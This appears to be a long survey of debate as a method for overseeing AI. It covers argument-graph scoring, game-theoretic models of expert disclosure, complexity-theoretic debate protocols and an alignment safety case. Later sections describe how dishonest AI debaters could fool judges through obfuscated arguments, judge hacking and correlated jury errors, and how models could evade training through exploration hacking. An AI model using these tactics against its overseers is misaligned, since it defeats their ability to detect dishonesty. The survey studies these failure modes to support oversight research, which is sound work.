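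Giovannelli and Kent found a reversal like this in practice. They had an empiricist and a supernaturalist debate free will, running ten five-round debates for each set of weights, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator used only logic or weighed logic and ethics equally. The supernaturalist did better when the adjudicator used only ethics, although the supernaturalist's arguments were similar. Whether free will exists is not an ethical question, but an adjudicator that uses only ethics decides it by a moral standard.

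Hiding the personas prevents the adjudicator from favouring a label, but the adjudicator's standards can still favour one persona's way of arguing. The supernaturalist lost under the logical standard because its metaphysical claims failed challenges about whether they could be falsified.

A second experiment added a phenomenologist, who reasons from conscious experience. Final beliefs, including those of the two original members, then varied less between repeated debates. Giovannelli and Kent regard this reduced variation as refinement, but there is no correct answer to compare the beliefs with, and members could also converge on a mistake.

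### What does the formal rule guarantee?

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD responds to corrections in the right direction. Adding an argument on the claim's side, or raising the starting score of one already there, can never lower the claim's final score, and doing either on the other side can never raise it. The rule also always gives the same result for the same graph, so anyone can check how the scores led to the answer. When a model explains its answer in prose, however, its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

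These guarantees apply only once the graph exists. They do not ensure that the arguments are true or that the model has included every important one, and they do not explain why it rated an argument at 0.9. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) tries to improve the arguments and ratings by using the results of the formal rule to train both the model that writes the arguments and the model that scores them. It also allows the answer "uncertain".

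Systems that use the grounded extension have the same weakness, because a model still has to supply the attacks. In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), three perspectives, all played by a language model, propose answers and decide which of the others' proposals to attack. They made zero, two, three and six attacks across four queries. Six is the maximum for three proposals, and the grounded extension is then empty because every proposal attacks every other.

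Repetition can also distort a claim's score. If a claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacking argument with a score of 0.6, DF-QuAD lowers the claim's score to 0.2. If a second model makes the same point in different words, the score falls to 0.08, as if there were two independent objections. Jin and colleagues filter out arguments that are too similar to earlier ones. Ng and colleagues tried merging similar arguments, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

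Jin and colleagues also test which arguments mattered by removing one link at a time from the graph and recomputing the scores. But if a separate judge model is confident enough in another answer, their system can overrule the result by looking for a link whose removal would make that answer win. The altered graph no longer explains how the system reached its decision, because the judge's preference determined which link to remove.

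A person can also correct the graph directly. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly classifies a claim as false because the model rated a fallacious objection at 0.9. A user notices the fallacy and lowers the rating to 0.5, which changes the answer to "true". If the user had missed the fallacy, the answer would have stayed wrong, even though the graph accurately showed how the system reached it.

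## When do opposed experts bring out the truth before a less informed judge?

In judge-mediated debate, the judge works out the answer from what interested parties choose to say, rather than computing it with a voting or scoring rule. Economists have used game theory to study this situation since the 1980s. Unlike the gameboard simulations, their models specify what is true, so economists can compare the judge's decision with the right one. The results depend on what the parties want, whether they can prove what they say, and how much the judge has time to hear.

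### When the parties can prove what they say

Suppose a car passed six of ten safety tests and failed four. Paul wants the judge to think the car is safe, and Olga wants the judge to think it is unsafe. Both have all ten test certificates, which nobody can forge. Paul shows the six passes and Olga shows the four failures, so the judge sees every result although neither of them wanted to give a full account.

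Opposed experts bring out the truth assuming that nobody can forge evidence and that, for each fact, some party holds it and gains by showing it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the parties may not need competition. If the judge knows that Paul has all ten certificates and Paul shows six passes, the judge can conclude that there are only six, because Paul would have shown a seventh if he had one. For a judge without these advantages, competition is not generally sufficient, but it can make up for their absence if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

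An opposing expert can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication, as this calculation shows. Suppose the car is equally likely to pass or fail each test, and Paul has an 80% chance of holding any given certificate. A naive judge learns nothing from silence about a test and guesses. A sophisticated judge knows how likely each party is to hold a certificate and uses this to infer the more likely result from silence. The table shows how often each judge is right about a test result.

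| Judge | Paul alone | Paul and Olga, who also holds 80% | Paul and Olga, who holds only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Sophisticated | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An equally well-informed opponent raises the naive judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while a poorly informed one raises it by only 5. Neither opponent improves the sophisticated judge's accuracy. When Olga holds few certificates, the sophisticated judge treats an unmentioned test as evidence against Paul, because such a test is four times as likely to be a failure as a pass.

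*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a related model by Shin (1994), in which two parties dispute how much one owes the other. Each party may receive evidence that the amount is above or below certain levels, and can withhold evidence but not falsify it. In one equilibrium, each party reports only the evidence that helps its case.

### When the parties can only make claims

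When an expert can't prove a claim, the judge has to consider what reason the expert has to tell the truth. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for unverifiable claims that a speaker can make without effort or penalty, and Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of it has one expert. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the expert always wants 10 more than the right amount. If the judge believed any exact figure the expert gave, the expert would report 10 more than the right amount.

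The expert can still credibly say "low" or "high". If "low" means below 30 and "high" means above 30, the judge chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the right budget is exactly 30, the expert wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The expert therefore prefers to say "low" when the right budget is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30, so both messages are honest. The judge can't learn more than this from the expert. An expert who wanted at least 25 more than the right budget couldn't credibly tell the judge anything.

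A second expert with the same bias can help the judge find the truth if both experts report at the same time and do not collude. The judge can then choose the lower of the two figures. If the right budget is 50 and one expert says so, the other gains nothing by naming a higher figure, which the judge would ignore, or a lower one, which both experts would dislike. But Battaglini (1999) points out in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that the experts could agree beforehand to exaggerate. If both say 60, the judge chooses 60 and both get exactly what they want.

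The arrangement also fails if the experts speak in turn. If the first says 55, the second has no reason to correct it, since both would rather have 55 than 50. Krishna and Morgan (2001) prove in *A Model of Expertise* that two biased experts who report in turn never reveal everything in equilibrium. They find that a second expert is useful only if the two are biased in opposite directions. An expert who wants a smaller budget has little reason to endorse an inflated one, so the judge can learn from agreement between opposed experts. Krishna and Morgan also show that allowing a rebuttal can bring out the whole truth when the experts are opposed.

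Battaglini finds that opposed experts who report at the same time can fully reveal the truth when their biases add up to no more than half the range of possible answers. In the budget example, one expert could want 10 more and the other 10 less, since their biases total 20 and half the range is 50. The judge would have to respond to contradictory reports with a choice that leaves neither expert better off for lying. Battaglini considers such equilibria implausible, and proves that truthful reporting breaks down if there is even a small chance that an expert makes an honest mistake.

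### Experts who want different things

Battaglini's main result is that the judge can do much better when there are several things to decide. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates this with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing expert wants more for education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing expert wants more for the military. Both experts know the right amounts.

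The policymaker should ask the right-wing expert about education and the left-wing expert about the military. Suppose the right amounts are 40 for education and 30 for the military. The left-wing expert would like more than 40 for education, but it can only influence the military figure. It agrees with the policymaker that 30 is best for the military, so it reports 30. The right-wing expert reports 40 for education for the same reason. The policymaker learns both figures, however extreme the experts are.

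An expert can be biased on more than one item. Suppose an expert wants 20 more units for education and 10 more for the military. If its report can only move money at a rate of one more unit for education to two fewer for the military, the loss on the military cancels any small gain on education, so the expert has no reason to misreport. Battaglini shows that the judge can find a question for each expert that limits its report in this way, and that the answers together reveal everything, unless the two experts' biases lie along the same line.

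That exception includes experts who want exactly opposite things. If one wants 20 more for education and the other wants 20 less, neither is a reliable source on education. PRO and CON are in this position when arguing over a single issue. Battaglini's result therefore supports consulting experts with different interests, but it doesn't show that two experts who simply take opposite sides will reveal the truth.

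The result also requires the judge to know what each expert wants, and its original form puts no limits on the possible answers. Ambrus and Takahashi show why limits matter. Suppose the budget is 100, the right-wing expert says education needs 70, and the left-wing expert says the military needs 60. At least one of them is lying, but the policymaker can't tell which. Here, the policymaker can deter both from lying by threatening to spend everything on healthcare if their figures add up to more than 100.

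No such threat works against two strongly biased experts who want opposite things, because whatever hurts one helps the other. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that, when the possible answers are bounded, experts with arbitrarily large biases can reveal everything only if the same possible answer is worst in both experts' directions of bias. The healthcare option meets this condition because it gives the least possible to both education and the military. If the possible answers form a disc, which has no corners, the condition holds only when both experts are biased in exactly the same direction.

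Ambrus and Takahashi also consider a judge whose decision must change only slightly when the two reports differ slightly, which is sensible if experts make small errors. For a flat region without corners, such as the disc, full revelation is then impossible unless the experts' biases, however small, point in exactly the same direction. But experts can usually convey some information as long as their biases are not completely opposed.

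Thordal-Le Quement finds that a judge who pays to consult experts one after another, without knowing which are biased, can be worse off with more experts, more trustworthy experts or cheaper consultations. This happens because biased experts, who want to push the decision as high as possible, imitate unbiased ones to discourage the judge from asking anyone else.

### When the judge can hear only two arguments

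Debaters may be able to prove every fact but not have time to present them all. Glazer and Rubinstein study a question that depends on five equally important aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters. The right answer is the one that at least three aspects support. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can't lie and can only cite aspects that favour their own side. The judge can hear only two arguments in total.

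There are 32 possible combinations of aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein count the number in which the judge decides wrongly under each set of rules.

| Who speaks | What Paul needs to win | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul alone | Any two aspects | 10 |
| Paul alone | Two aspects from 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both at once, one argument each | The best possible rule | 5 |
| Paul first, then Olga | The best possible rule | 3 |

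Under the first rule, Paul wins wrongly whenever exactly two aspects favour him, which happens in ten combinations. The second rule divides the aspects into two groups. If at least three aspects favour Paul, at least two of them are in the same group, so he always wins when he should. He wins wrongly only when exactly two aspects favour him and both are in the same group, which happens in four combinations.

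Adding an opponent therefore reduces mistakes from four to three, but only if the debaters speak in turn. If they speak at the same time, the judge does worse than when questioning a lone advocate well. Choosing a better rule for the lone advocate prevents six mistakes, while adding an opponent prevents only one more, so the result of comparing debate with consultancy can depend heavily on how well the judge questions the consultant.

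### Why a reply's meaning depends on what it answers

Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule for speaking in turn specifies which replies are good enough to defeat each opening argument.

| Paul cites aspect | Olga wins only if she replies with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If Paul cites aspect 1 and Olga replies with aspect 3, she loses, although all aspects are equally important. The judge infers that aspect 2 favours Paul, because Olga would otherwise have cited it and won. With aspects 1 and 2 favouring Paul and aspect 3 favouring Olga, Paul is right unless both remaining aspects favour Olga, so the probability that he is right is 75%. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that this probability is only 20% if Olga replies with aspect 2.

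The order of arguments also matters. Aspects 1 and 3 don't defeat each other, so whichever one Paul cites first survives a reply that cites the other. An argument graph with fixed attacks can't represent this, because the strength of a reply depends partly on what the speaker could have said instead.

People seem to interpret replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education has improved in most capital cities, after an opponent has proved that it got worse in Bangkok. The students could answer with equally good evidence from Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels. A speaker who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to admit that evidence from Manila would not have helped.

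These intuitions don't necessarily lead to good decisions. If the rule can only distinguish Far Eastern cities from others, the best rule for debaters who speak in turn leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a lone advocate to cite two cities from the same group leads to only four. Even with the best rule, the judge has to interpret silence as the debaters expect. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium of the same game in which each debater cites the first available aspect in numerical order, and the judge again makes seven mistakes.

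Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate that always produces the right winner. Paul names three aspects that he claims favour him, and Olga wins if she can prove that one of them favours her. If Paul deserves to win, he can name three that do favour him, and Olga can't refute him. If he doesn't, any list he gives contains a false claim, which Olga can disprove. The judge needs at most one proven fact to reach the right answer because Paul has to make claims that Olga can check.

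### Debates about features of the world

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a model specifically for debate between AI systems before a judge. They did not use Dung's argument graphs, which take the structure of the arguments as given, because they wanted to connect arguments to an underlying world.

In their "feature debate", a world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number that depends on some of these features, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The debate proceeds in four steps:

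1. Both debaters see the whole world and choose their answers at the same time.
2. They take turns to reveal one feature each, for N rounds.
3. The judge starts with correct probabilities for all possible worlds and updates them after each revelation.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

The judge can check one feature, so Kovařík and Carey assume that nobody lies. The judge draws sound statistical inferences from the revealed features but treats them as if the debaters had not selected them strategically.

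If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them, so the judge learns the truth whatever the opponent does. With even one more feature, the debate can fail completely.

The clearest failure is a question about whether several things are all true. Suppose a car has K = 10 parts, each equally likely to be sound or faulty, and it is safe only if all ten are sound. In fact they are. The honest debater answers "yes" and reveals one sound part per turn, while the opponent answers "no" and reveals irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the seats. After N rounds, K − N parts remain unknown, so the judge's estimate that the car is safe is

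(1/2)^(K − N)

After five rounds this is 1/32, or about 3%, and the false answer wins. After nine rounds it is still only 50%. The honest debater needs all ten rounds to prove the answer. If a part had been faulty, an honest debater arguing for "no" could have proved that in one round.

This failure depends on the judge being naive. The opponent has seen every part and, if one were faulty, could have won immediately by revealing it. A judge who drew inferences from silence, as Glazer and Rubinstein's judge does, would therefore conclude after one round that no part was faulty. The designer could also require the debater who answers "no" to name the faulty part, and the honest debater could then refute that claim in one move.

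For similar reasons, Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters commit to broader claims. In their example, the debaters disagree over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater claims that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debaters narrow the dispute to the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check. The best-known guarantees for judges with limited computing power also rely on narrowing a dispute this way.

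### Unstable and stalled debates

On some questions, such as whether the number of faulty parts is odd, the judge stays uncertain until the last feature is revealed. If each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every part, because the last one could still change the answer. If a single debater doesn't have enough turns to reveal all the parts, the best strategy for both debaters is to answer "50%", even though that answer is always wrong.

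If faults are rare, the judge's opinion swings back and forth instead. Suppose each of ten parts has a 1% chance of being faulty, but in this car all ten are. The judge initially puts the probability that the number of faults is odd at 9%. This rises to 92% after the first fault is revealed, falls to 7% after the second and rises to 93% after the third. Each time, the judge is confident that there are no more faults, so the last person to reveal one wins.

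Kovařík and Carey propose testing for this problem by changing who speaks last. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably not finding the truth. But the test would not detect the failure in the safe-car example, where the false answer wins after five rounds whoever speaks last.

A debater can also stall by raising a misleading objection that takes a long time to answer. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. When the opponent reveals the problem, the judge's estimate collapses, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix. Some problems need several turns to explain away. Suppose an honest debater needs five of ten turns to prove the answer. Three objections that each take two turns to answer leave only four, so the judge decides before hearing the full case.

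### When the arguments simply add up

The same model works better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer. The judge can then add up the facts' strengths in log-odds, just as the optimal voting rule adds up the votes of independent experts. Each debater does best by presenting its strongest facts, and the speaking order doesn't matter.

A short debate can still mislead the judge if one side has a few strong facts and the other has many weak ones. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, twelve facts each add 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes", and three facts each subtract 1. All the evidence together gives log-odds of 6 − 3 = 3, or a 95% probability of "yes". If each side presents one fact per round, the log-odds after three rounds are 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, or a probability of only 18%. The probability reaches 50% after six rounds and 95% after twelve.

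### What the experts know

In most of these models, both experts know everything relevant and differ only in what they want or which answer they defend.

| Model | What the experts know | Can they make false claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Shin | Each may hold evidence that the other lacks | No |
| Austen-Smith | Each sees only partial evidence | Yes |
| Krishna and Morgan | Both know the truth | Yes |
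| Battaglini | Both know the truth, apart from rare errors | Yes |
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Both know all five aspects | No |
| Kovařík and Carey | Both see the whole world | No |

One reason for this assumption is that it makes the mathematics easier. In Austen-Smith's 1993 approach, each expert instead sees a random sample of evidence. Battaglini describes this as more realistic, but so difficult to analyse with several dimensions that it has produced only examples in that case. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters who observe the world imperfectly as a possible extension, but do not analyse them.

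Dropping the assumption weakens the strongest results. In Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free debate, suppose only two aspects favour Paul, so he has to include one false claim in his list of three. If Olga has an 80% chance of knowing the truth about each aspect, Paul gets away with the lie 20% of the time. In the safe-car example, suppose the honest debater has enough turns but only a 90% chance of knowing the condition of each part. The debater then has only a 35% chance of being able to prove that all ten are sound.

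Silence also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sound or to have one fault, and Olga would reveal any fault she found. Her silence proves that the car is sound if she never misses a fault, but makes it only 83% likely to be sound if she has a 20% chance of missing one. A judge who doesn't know how thorough she is can't calculate this figure.

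## What can theory guarantee, and under which assumptions?

In the economists' models, the experts' motives and knowledge limit what a judge can learn. Computer scientists have studied a different limit, the amount of computation the judge can carry out. They have proved that a judge who hears two much more capable debaters argue can answer far harder questions than the judge could alone, but the proofs make strong assumptions about the debaters, their arguments and the judge.

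### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a game in which two agents each answer the same question. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the developer can use an agent's opening answer without holding a debate.

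In one example, two agents, Alice and Bob, advise the judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she should lose, because she would be admitting that Bali is better than Alaska.

This debate follows a single line of argument, whereas a gameboard can collect arguments from across the graph, so the judge never hears most of the possible arguments about holidays. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching one game of Go between two professionals. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the result is evidence about which player is better.

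The proposal rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

### The complexity result

To find out what the game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

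Such a program can answer the questions in the class P on its own. If an advocate gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a large number has a factor in a certain range. If an opponent can reply, the judge can settle questions one level higher in a hierarchy of harder problems, and each extra turn adds another level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which player would win a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

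According to the theorem, every question in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which the correct side wins if both debaters play perfectly. The debaters need unlimited computing power, and the judge must be an error-free program suited to the problem. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only". The theorem shows that limited computing power need not limit what a judge can supervise, but it doesn't show that a person reading ordinary prose will reach the truth.

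### How a dispute narrows to one step

In the game of Irving and colleagues, an agent can make a broad claim and its opponent can force it to be more specific. The feature debates of Kovařík and Carey don't allow this.

They illustrate this by counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test a hundred. Alice therefore has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice has to split that half, and they continue in the same way.

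| Disputed range | Actual number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 25 | 26 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 11 |
| 75–99 | 4 | 5 |
| 88–99 | 2 | 3 |
| 88–93 | 1 | 2 |
| 91–93 | 0 | 1 |
| 91–92 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

After seven splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge can refute it by dividing 91 by 7. If she had said 25 at the start and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to point to. The number of splits grows slowly with the size of the range, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes about 30 splits.

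The same method works for a long simulation with no randomness. Alice gives the simulation's state at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in a debate by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to be sure of deciding correctly.

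They keep this number low with a technique called cross-examination, which they trace to a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation. Bob either accepts them all or gives the position of a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the position Bob gives, Alice's result for that step, and the step's two inputs. For a computation with s elementary logical steps, this takes at most

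log₂(s) + 3 queries.

If there are a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which step to check and three more to check it. Working backwards through the computation one level at a time, as in the prime debate, can take about a million queries if the steps form a single chain.

Cross-examination can also replace most of the judge's work. Instead of running a long program to check the debate, the judge has Alice write out what the program would do and has Bob point to an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this idea to prove that, for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that no method can do much better when the answer depends on all n bits of the question. The judge must then read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits, even if it may decide partly at random and be wrong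 a third of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But their formula gives a limit this low only if the check takes about as many steps as the question has bits. The limit rises to 43 queries if the number of steps is the square of the number of bits, and to 63 if it is the cube, though these are still very few queries for a judge.

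The debaters do far more work, since Alice has to write out every step, and the proof gives both of them unlimited computing power. The count also assumes that the judge only has to read bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate would need if some steps required a human value judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts consultations of human judgement instead of bits, and proposes an "instance-optimal" protocol, meaning one in which the number of consultations suits the particular question.

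### When the debaters are unequal

Bob has to find the false half at every split in the prime debate. Suppose he is right at 95% of splits, and Alice starts telling the truth as soon as he picks a true half by mistake. He then wins 70% of debates about the first hundred numbers, but only 21% of those about the first billion.

An honest debater may also lack the computing power to find the right answer. Counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰ takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any real debater could carry out. Courts have a similar problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that American prosecutors often have more resources than the defence, which distorts the outcomes of trials.

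In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate to deal with unequal computing power between debaters. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the aim is that the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage from exponential resources. This narrows the range of questions to those with a known procedure for reaching the answer, which the honest debater can carry out in polynomial time, with human judgement available for individual steps. For example, a safety review might consist of thousands of small checks that a person could make one at a time but would never finish.

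People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate it. Alice claims that the procedure probably ends in "yes", and Bob disputes this:

1. Alice estimates the probability that the next step gives "yes".
2. The debaters jointly produce a random number that neither can control. This number and Alice's estimate determine the result of the step.
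3. Bob lets the debate continue, or stops it by claiming that Alice's estimate is wrong.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples that one step many times and rules against Alice if her estimate is too far off.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

When Alice's claim is true, she has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever Bob does, provided that small errors in the steps cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. A number K measures this sensitivity. If every human judgement became one percentage point more likely to be "yes", the chance of a final "yes" could change by at most K points.

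The number of samples the judge needs grows with the square of K but doesn't depend directly on the length of the procedure. Even when K is 1, the formula in Holland and colleagues' version requires about 29 million samples of the disputed step, because Alice loses if her estimate is off by a sixth of a percentage point. If K is 1,000, it requires a million times as many. In proofs of this kind, theorists rarely look for the smallest number that would work, so these figures aren't forecasts for a real debate. But a protocol that theorists call "efficient" may still require far more samples than human judges could provide.

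### Flaws that neither side can find

For many questions, no known procedure leads to the answer, so a debater can only offer an argument it has found. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras study such questions in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their model, the answer is "yes" exactly when there is a proof of it that someone with access to human judgement could check step by step.

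A dishonest debater can then use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She splits the range of possible factors up to the number's square root into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. She can do this without knowing the factors herself. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of these claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them in numbers this large. Bob has to guess which half to challenge, and Alice then splits that half in the same way, so he has to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row.

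Bob could avoid losing here by showing the judge the test. In other debates, he may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but no separate way to prove that.

A simple rule for the judge won't solve this problem. If Bob loses whenever he fails to find the flaw, Alice has a reason to make her arguments as confusing as possible. But if Alice loses whenever her argument is too long to check, honest debaters with long, correct arguments lose too. The judge may be unable to tell a long, correct argument from a confusing, flawed one without examining every step.

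In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice must then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge. In the prime example, Bob can give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which half contains the factor either, so she can't reliably show that his estimates are wrong.

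Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable. In a stable argument, the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

Suppose Alice is honest and has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Bob, who is dishonest, gives each step a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%. If the steps are independent, his estimates imply that the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice can challenge his estimates, but each is too low by a tenth of a percentage point, which a judge could hardly detect.

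An argument based on 1,000 independent measurements is much more stable. If each measurement has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, the majority is almost certain to be right, and this would still be true at 69.9% or even 60%.

The theorem doesn't establish that the questions people care about have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs and security reviews look like difficult cases, since one bad step or missed weakness can make the conclusion wrong. An honest debater might have to find a second, independent argument before the guarantee applies.

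### When the judge makes mistakes

These protocols reduce a large dispute to one small check, so a mistake in that check can decide the whole debate. The dishonest side may also be able to choose which check the judge makes. In the prime debate, Alice decided at every split where to put her extra prime. She would do better to end with 91, which many people mistake for a prime, than with 95, which is obviously divisible by 5.

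*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines the danger that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the paper shows that this could happen and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Debaters could learn to exploit such errors in training without anyone intending it. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) reports that a judge model is harder to fool when the debater has an opponent.

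A debater can exploit a judge's mistakes even if the judge is accurate on average. Suppose a debate could end with any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge always gets the same ten wrong. The judge is 99% accurate, but a debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten claims will win. Asking the judge again or adding more judges who make the same ten mistakes doesn't help.

Now suppose three judges are each wrong about 1% of claims, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is then wrong about only 0.3 claims in every 1,000 on average. This makes the jury much harder to exploit, but debaters who could choose from a million claims would still have roughly 300 that the majority gets wrong.

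Judges with unrelated errors are hard to find. Large juries of language models are cheap to create, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for a single MiniMax model. By a standard formula for averages, seven votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to barely more than one independent vote, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

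Carro and colleagues gave language models true or false prior beliefs and used them to test juries in debates. Increasing the jury from three to seven judges didn't significantly improve results. Discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge juries from 58% to 64%. In juries made up of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% after discussion, though this drop could be due to chance. The judges on the varied juries differed in both model and assigned persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

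In homogeneous juries, judges in the minority were also more likely to give up a correct answer than an incorrect one. With seven judges, 16.5% of minority judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, while 8.6% of those who started out wrong switched to the right one. In varied juries, 11.1% switched to the wrong answer and 27.8% to the right one. Discussion can therefore remove the independent opinions that make a jury useful, especially if its members start with the same bias.

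The debaters in these experiments defended statements the researchers assigned them. They didn't search for claims that the jury would get wrong, so the results provide little evidence about the worst case, which Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial.

### From winning debates to an honest system

Even a perfect judge would only ensure that honest debaters win. A developer also needs a reason to believe that training on such debates produces a system that stays honest in use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving set out what this would take in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does alignment research inside the company that developed it and is not extremely superhuman. The argument has four links:

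1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate gives honest answers.
3. The system remains honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate a small number of mistakes.

The first link requires training to converge on strong play, which the complexity theorems assume. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that training could be unstable. Agents might learn to be honest, forget how to answer a lie, and then start losing to dishonest opponents.

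The system must also have tried enough strategies during training. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies, so training never rewards or penalises them. For example, two copies of a model might both avoid pointing out a certain kind of flaw, and neither would lose a debate because of it. Buhl and colleagues call for exploration guarantees to rule this out. One idea is to check that the debaters would gain little by trying further strategies, but researchers don't yet know whether this would work.

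The theorems support the second link only if the honest side has a procedure it can carry out or a stable argument, and the judge has no errors that the other side can exploit. Whether real debates give a reliable training signal is an empirical question, and Elasky and colleagues say their experiments test only this narrower requirement, not the full safety case. Holland and colleagues argue that a system that gives honest answers in a debate may still be pursuing other, unwanted aims.

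For the third link, Buhl and colleagues rely on continuing to train the system during use. This training can correct a tendency to give dishonest answers only after some have appeared, so the third link depends on the fourth. They consider it reasonable to treat internal alignment research as low-stakes if the surrounding software is secure enough. A false research result may do little harm if someone finds it before acting on it, but continued training can't undo a single action that causes serious damage.

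## What have experiments with weaker judges found?

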